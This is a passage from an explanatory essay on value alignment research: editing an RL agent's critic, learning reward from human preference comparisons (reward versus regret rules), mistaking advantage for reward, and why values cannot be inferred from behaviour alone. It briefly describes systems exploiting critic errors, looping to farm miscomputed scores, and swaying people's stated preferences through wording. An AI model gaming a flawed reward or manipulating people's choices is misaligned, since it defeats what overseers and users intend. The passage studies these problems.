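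The effect of pressing Herd's button would depend on how the system chooses its actions.

| System | What chooses the action | Immediate effect of editing the critic | Possible effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | The actor | None | The actor slowly shifts towards what the critic now favours |
| LeCun's system when it plans | A search that uses the fixed costs and the critic | Different plans | New habits that copy those plans |
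| LeCun's system when it acts from habit | The policy module | None | The habit changes if the system starts planning in that situation |
| Chatbot trained with GRPO | The language model | No separate critic to edit | None |

LeCun's planning system is closest to what Herd had in mind. Suppose a delivery robot passes someone who has fallen over. The robot picks the action with the lowest total of a fixed intrinsic cost and a critic's score. Carrying on has an intrinsic cost of 1 and a critic's score of 1, for a total of 2. Stopping to help would drain the battery, so it has an intrinsic cost of 3 and a critic's score of 2, for a total of 5. If engineers lower the critic's score for helping from 2 to −2, the total falls to 1, and the robot stops the next time it plans. If they lower the score only to 0, the total is 3, and the robot still carries on.

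But a robot that has walked the same route a thousand times may not be planning. Its policy module would then take it past the person without using the edited critic. Engineers would have to make the robot plan whenever it met somebody in trouble, or have it practise such situations until the policy module had learned the new choice.

In an agent like the one in CoinRun, editing the critic might change the agent's behaviour little, even after further training. Suppose engineers raise the critic's score for standing beside the coin by 1. The prediction error then rises by 1 when the agent arrives there and falls by 1 when it moves on. In the usual form of this training method, an action gets credit for later errors as well as the first. With Langosco and colleagues' settings, each later error counts about 95% as much as the one before. The step towards the coin therefore gains 1 and loses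 about 0.95, a net gain of about 0.05.

The method relies mainly on rewards the agent actually receives, which limits how much the critic's mistakes, or engineers' edits to it, can affect the actor. If the agent happened to touch the coin, it would learn far more from the reward of 10 than from the edit. Unless the engineers froze the critic, training would also pull the edited score back towards a value consistent with the rewards.

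Changing the reward seems to work better for agents like this. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with misplaced coins, without reward, and used an algorithm to find two reward functions that both fit its earlier training. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. A person only had to pick which of two pictures showed the intended goal. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

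Those extra steps were only one two-thousandth of the original training, so habits may sometimes change quickly once the reward is right. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Most of the researchers work for or with the company that owns the algorithm, which is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two rough plans, one that intervenes on what a system wants and one that intervenes on its reward function. The first, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, closely resembles Herd's. One worry is that an edited system might simply convince itself that people were flourishing. Byrnes thinks it would not, because the system would judge that idea by its current values. Similarly, if someone threatened to blow up the moon, a person who loves it would not respond by learning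 to believe that it is a paper circle on the ceiling.

He is less reassuring about the risk of strengthening the wrong representation, such as one of a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. A planner would then search for whatever activated that representation most strongly, just as it would exploit any other error in the critic.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would test Herd's proposal most directly. Herd proposed editing a critic but did not try it, and Langosco and colleagues only examined one. A researcher could run the experiment by giving a CoinRun agent a world model, letting it plan with its critic, and training it with every coin at the right-hand wall. The researcher would then strengthen the connections from the network's representation of the coin to the critic, move the coins, and test the agent with no further training.

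If Herd is right, the agent should turn back for the coin in the first level where it plans, and still run past it when planning is switched off. The researcher should also strengthen the connections from something irrelevant, such as the background colour, to check that the edit had not just made the agent behave erratically. The researcher could then resume training, with the critic frozen in some agents and free to learn in others, to see whether the new goal spread to the agent's habits before it faded from the critic.

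A coin is an easy case because a researcher can add it to a picture or remove it and see exactly what the critic responds to. Nobody can do that with human flourishing, so an edit that passed this test could still fail with the values Herd wants to install.

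## Learning human values from human choices

Nobody can directly read the scores a person's critic assigns, so an AI system has to learn what people value indirectly, usually from their choices. Chatbot developers already do this when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. But if a critic produces those comparisons, they reflect predicted value as well as reward, and a system that treats one as the other can draw the wrong conclusions even when people compare the answers sincerely.

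### Two rules for what people prefer

To learn a reward function from people's choices between two short stretches of a robot's behaviour, developers have to assume how preferences depend on reward. Nearly all have assumed that people prefer the stretch with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people prefer the stretch that departs least from the best possible behaviour.

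Both rules allow for some randomness in people's answers. The usual rule is:

P(A over B) = σ(R_A − R_B)

R_A is the total reward during stretch A, and R_B is the total during stretch B. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between them into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

The alternative rule uses regret, which measures how much reward a stretch throws away:

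regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

P(A over B) = σ(regret_B − regret_A)

V* is the predicted value of a situation if the best possible choices are made from then on. Suppose two farmers start with a predicted value of 6. One eats his seed corn (stretch A) and the other plants most of hers (stretch B).

| | Stretch A | Stretch B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the stretch | 2 | 1 |
| Reward still available at the end | 0 | 5 |
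| Regret | 6 − (2 + 0) = 4 | 6 − (1 + 5) = 0 |
| Chance that people prefer it, if they judge by reward | 73% | 27% |
| Chance that people prefer it, if they judge by regret | 2% | 98% |

The regret of a single step is V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]. Without discounting, this is the negative of the reward prediction error of a critic that predicts perfectly and assumes the best possible behaviour. So under Knox's rule, people judge behaviour much as a good critic would.

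This formula works when actions have predictable results. When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues adjust it to ignore luck, so that buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They use each action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best available action. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. The regret of a stretch is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

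### Judging a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, coins added $1, and roadblocks cost $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the game's rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

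They measured how well each rule predicted preferences it had not been fitted to, using a loss that is lower for better predictions. Random guessing had a loss of 0.69, the reward rule 0.62, and the regret rule 0.57. These losses correspond to typically giving the option people chose a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret rule therefore predicted better than the reward rule, but neither predicted individual answers very well.

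The researchers designed the task so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would often struggle to work out the best route. This put the regret rule at some disadvantage, because it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. More direct evidence comes from pairs of drives with the same difference in reward, where people tended to prefer the drive that did more to improve the van's position. They were evidently considering what could happen after the drive ended.

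We would expect this if a critic influenced the participants' judgements, but it is not strong evidence for one. They had just learned what everything on the grid was worth, so they could have estimated the value of the rest of the journey by counting squares.

Knox and colleagues also used each rule to learn a reward function from the preferences, then worked out the best way to drive under that function. With all the data, or as little as a tenth of it, both rules led to nearly perfect driving. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret rule did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the reward rule. Without that batch, the reward rule led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

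One reason is that, under the reward rule, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change people's preferences between drives of equal length. Suppose the van loses 1 for each move, and compare two drives of three moves each. If every move earned 1 instead, both totals would rise by 6 and the difference between them would stay the same. But the van's best behaviour would change from hurrying to its destination to driving around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret rule avoids this problem. If people followed it, a system given every possible comparison infinitely many times would learn a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

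### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret while developers assume that they judge by reward, the network that developers call a reward model has learned advantages instead of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences of using those advantages as if they were rewards.

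If the network learns the advantages perfectly, the mistake doesn't harm the final behaviour. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a system that maximises its total score will always choose the best action. But the reinforcement learning is wasted effort, because the system could have just picked the highest-scoring action each time.

Errors in the network's scores can cause trouble, depending on how the scores are used. Suppose each move has a reward of −1. A move away from the destination has an advantage of −2, because the van must make another move to undo it. The move back has an advantage of 0. Suppose also that the network scores every move 1.5 too high, an error that comparisons between drives of equal length can't reveal. Moving away then scores −0.5 and moving back scores 1.5, so each round trip totals 1. A system that treats these scores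 as rewards will shuttle back and forth forever, but one that picks the highest-scoring move will still drive to the destination.

If the scores are too low instead, a system can learn to finish too soon. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests with simulated preferences and found that the best score available from going round in a loop predicted well which kind of system would do better. They reduced the problem by including comparisons that continued past the end of a task, where nothing more happens and every reward is 0. This pushed the best score in each situation towards 0, but not all the way.

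They think the same confusion affects chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as if nothing later in the conversation mattered. This would be strange if the score were a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already takes the future into account. For example, when a student asks for the answer to a homework problem, a rater may prefer a reply that gives a hint because they expect the student to learn more in the end. The network's score for the hint then includes that prediction.

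Both interpretations lead to the same training method, so the success of chatbots doesn't show which is correct. But if the second is right, a reward model would have copied something closer to the output of people's critics than to the rewards that trained those critics. It would also have copied the critics' mistakes, such as a rater's false belief that hints help students who are already lost.

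### Training people to follow a rule

Developers could also try to make people's answers fit the rule assumed in their software. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with a similar delivery game.

Showing people the total reward or the regret of each drive moved their preferences towards the corresponding rule, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. But this isn't practical, because developers who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves also worked, in a test with ten people in each group.

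The researchers then taught other people a rule in the delivery game and tested them in a new game about a spaceship. Training in the reward rule carried over to the new game, but training in the regret rule had no measurable effect on how closely people followed the regret rule. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to improve, because even untrained people followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the reward rule.

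The third method changed only the question people were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards the reward rule. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the original game, but with nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. They had taught everyone the true rewards in the game, so they could check whether the answers led to a better reward function. The answers usually did, but people trained in the reward rule followed it closely and their answers still led to a poor reward function. The researchers attribute this to what the rule fails to capture. Nobody could run such a check for honesty or freedom, because nobody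 knows the true rewards. Developers who trained people to judge honesty by a convenient rule might get very consistent answers that had little to do with what those people valued.

### Separating wants from bad planning

Suppose someone wants a larger harvest but prefers to eat her seed corn because she wrongly predicts that it wouldn't grow. A system that assumes she recognises the best behaviour will conclude that she cares little about harvests. To avoid this mistake, it would have to learn both what she wants and how well she plans.

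Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's values and biases can't both be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The resulting policy is π = p(R). An observer who knows π completely still can't tell which p and R produced it, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

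Take the smoker who wants to quit. Each of these explanations fits everything she will ever do:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy, and sometimes a cigarette | Fairly well, but she gives in when a cigarette is close |
| Exactly the things she does | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
| The opposite of the things she does | She always does what she wants least |
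| Nothing | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the last three explanations can fit any behaviour. Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each explanation. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The last three contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

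The first explanation can also be reversed, so that she wants illness and is systematically bad at getting it. Flipping the signs of both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra characters, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of her values from its opposite.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the others, because it would have to include precise details of human irrationality. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include that difference.

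A system that knows nothing about how well someone plans could serve them very badly. Whatever it does for them, some reward function that fits their behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this problem among the drawbacks of learning from demonstrations, and presents human feedback as a way around the difficulty of specifying rewards. But comparing two answers is also behaviour, so learning values from comparisons still requires an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they choose. The rules about reward and regret are two such assumptions, and neither follows from the choices themselves.

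One objection is that people understand each other well enough. For example, they assume that a chess player who loses every game is trying to win and playing badly, not trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and explain this by assumptions that people share about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them might be enough for a system to learn the rest from data. A language model could pick up many of them from text, where people often explain one another's mistakes, but its designers would still be assuming that those explanations were mostly right.

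### What knowledge of the critic could add

If neuroscientists could find someone's critic and read its scores, some of the bad explanations would become much less plausible. It would be hard to argue that the smoker always does what she wants least if her brain strengthened whatever led to situations with a high predicted value. This still assumes that a high predicted value means something seems good to her, but few people would object to that.

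The scores could also help separate wants from mistakes. Suppose a woman's critic gives planting the corn a low score before her first harvest and a high score afterwards, with no change in how rewarding she finds food. Researchers could then conclude that her original choice came from a bad prediction, not from indifference to the harvest.

Other cases, such as addiction, would remain difficult. In Redish's model of addiction, the predicted value of a drug is higher than the reward it gives. Someone who knew both could call the difference an error, but that assumes predictions should be judged by reward. By that standard, people who would refuse even harmless heroin are making a mistake.

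If the brain has several critics, someone also has to decide which of them represents the person. In a case like Elliot's, reading values from the critic might miss some that the patient could still express. A complete map of the brain would show how these parts interact, but not which of them to count as the person's values.

So knowledge of the critic could provide many of the facts that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, and replace guesses about how a particular person makes predictions with measurements. But it could not determine which predictions, rewards or second thoughts should count.

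### Copying scores or modelling their source

If human values do come from a critic, a designer can try to copy the scores people's critics give now, or to model the rewards and experience that produced those scores. Copying is easier because it requires only people's choices and a reasonable rule for interpreting them. Modelling requires a list of innate rewards, which nobody has, and a lot of information about each person's life. But a designer could use such a model to predict how someone would feel about situations they had never considered, as Sotala hoped to do with his recipe.

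The two approaches lead to different advice when people hold values they will later regret. Suppose a man of 30 works every weekend and seldom visits his father. His critic scores weekend work at 5 and a visit at 2, partly because his manager praises him every Monday. After his father dies, he will wish he had visited more often, and would score the visits at 6 and the work at 1.

A system that copied his present scores would help him find more weekend work. One that modelled what produced those scores could notice how much the praise had influenced him, predict the regret, and suggest a visit. Most people would probably think the second system understood him better.

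Now suppose a woman discovers that her employer is cheating its customers. Her critic scores reporting the fraud at 6 and staying silent at 1. If she reports it, she will lose her job, spend ten years in poverty, and come to think that honesty is foolish. Her critic would then score reporting at 1 and silence at 5. A system that modelled how her values would develop could predict this regret just as accurately and might advise her to keep quiet, whereas a system that copied her present scores would help her report the fraud.

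Here many people would side with her younger self. Both regrets come from real experience, and in both cases the later critic has more information than the earlier one. To trust the man's regret but not the woman's, a designer must decide which experiences improve a person's judgement and which damage it. The claim that grief showed the man something he had overlooked, whereas poverty wore the woman down, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the model of her learning would be equally accurate without it.

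A designer could avoid some of these judgements by combining the approaches. The system would predict what was likely to happen, tell the person, and then follow what they then preferred. The man might well decide to visit his father. The woman might still want to report the fraud after hearing that she would lose her job and regret her honesty, in which case her present values would have stayed the same despite the information most likely to change them.

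This still leaves the system with a lot of influence. It would choose which parts of the future to describe and how to ask for a decision, and the delivery game showed that even a small change of wording can affect what people prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's judgements of their own values. They suggest that manipulation could be recognised by checking whether a system pushes people into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. But applying that test requires knowing the person's reward function, which can't be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions.
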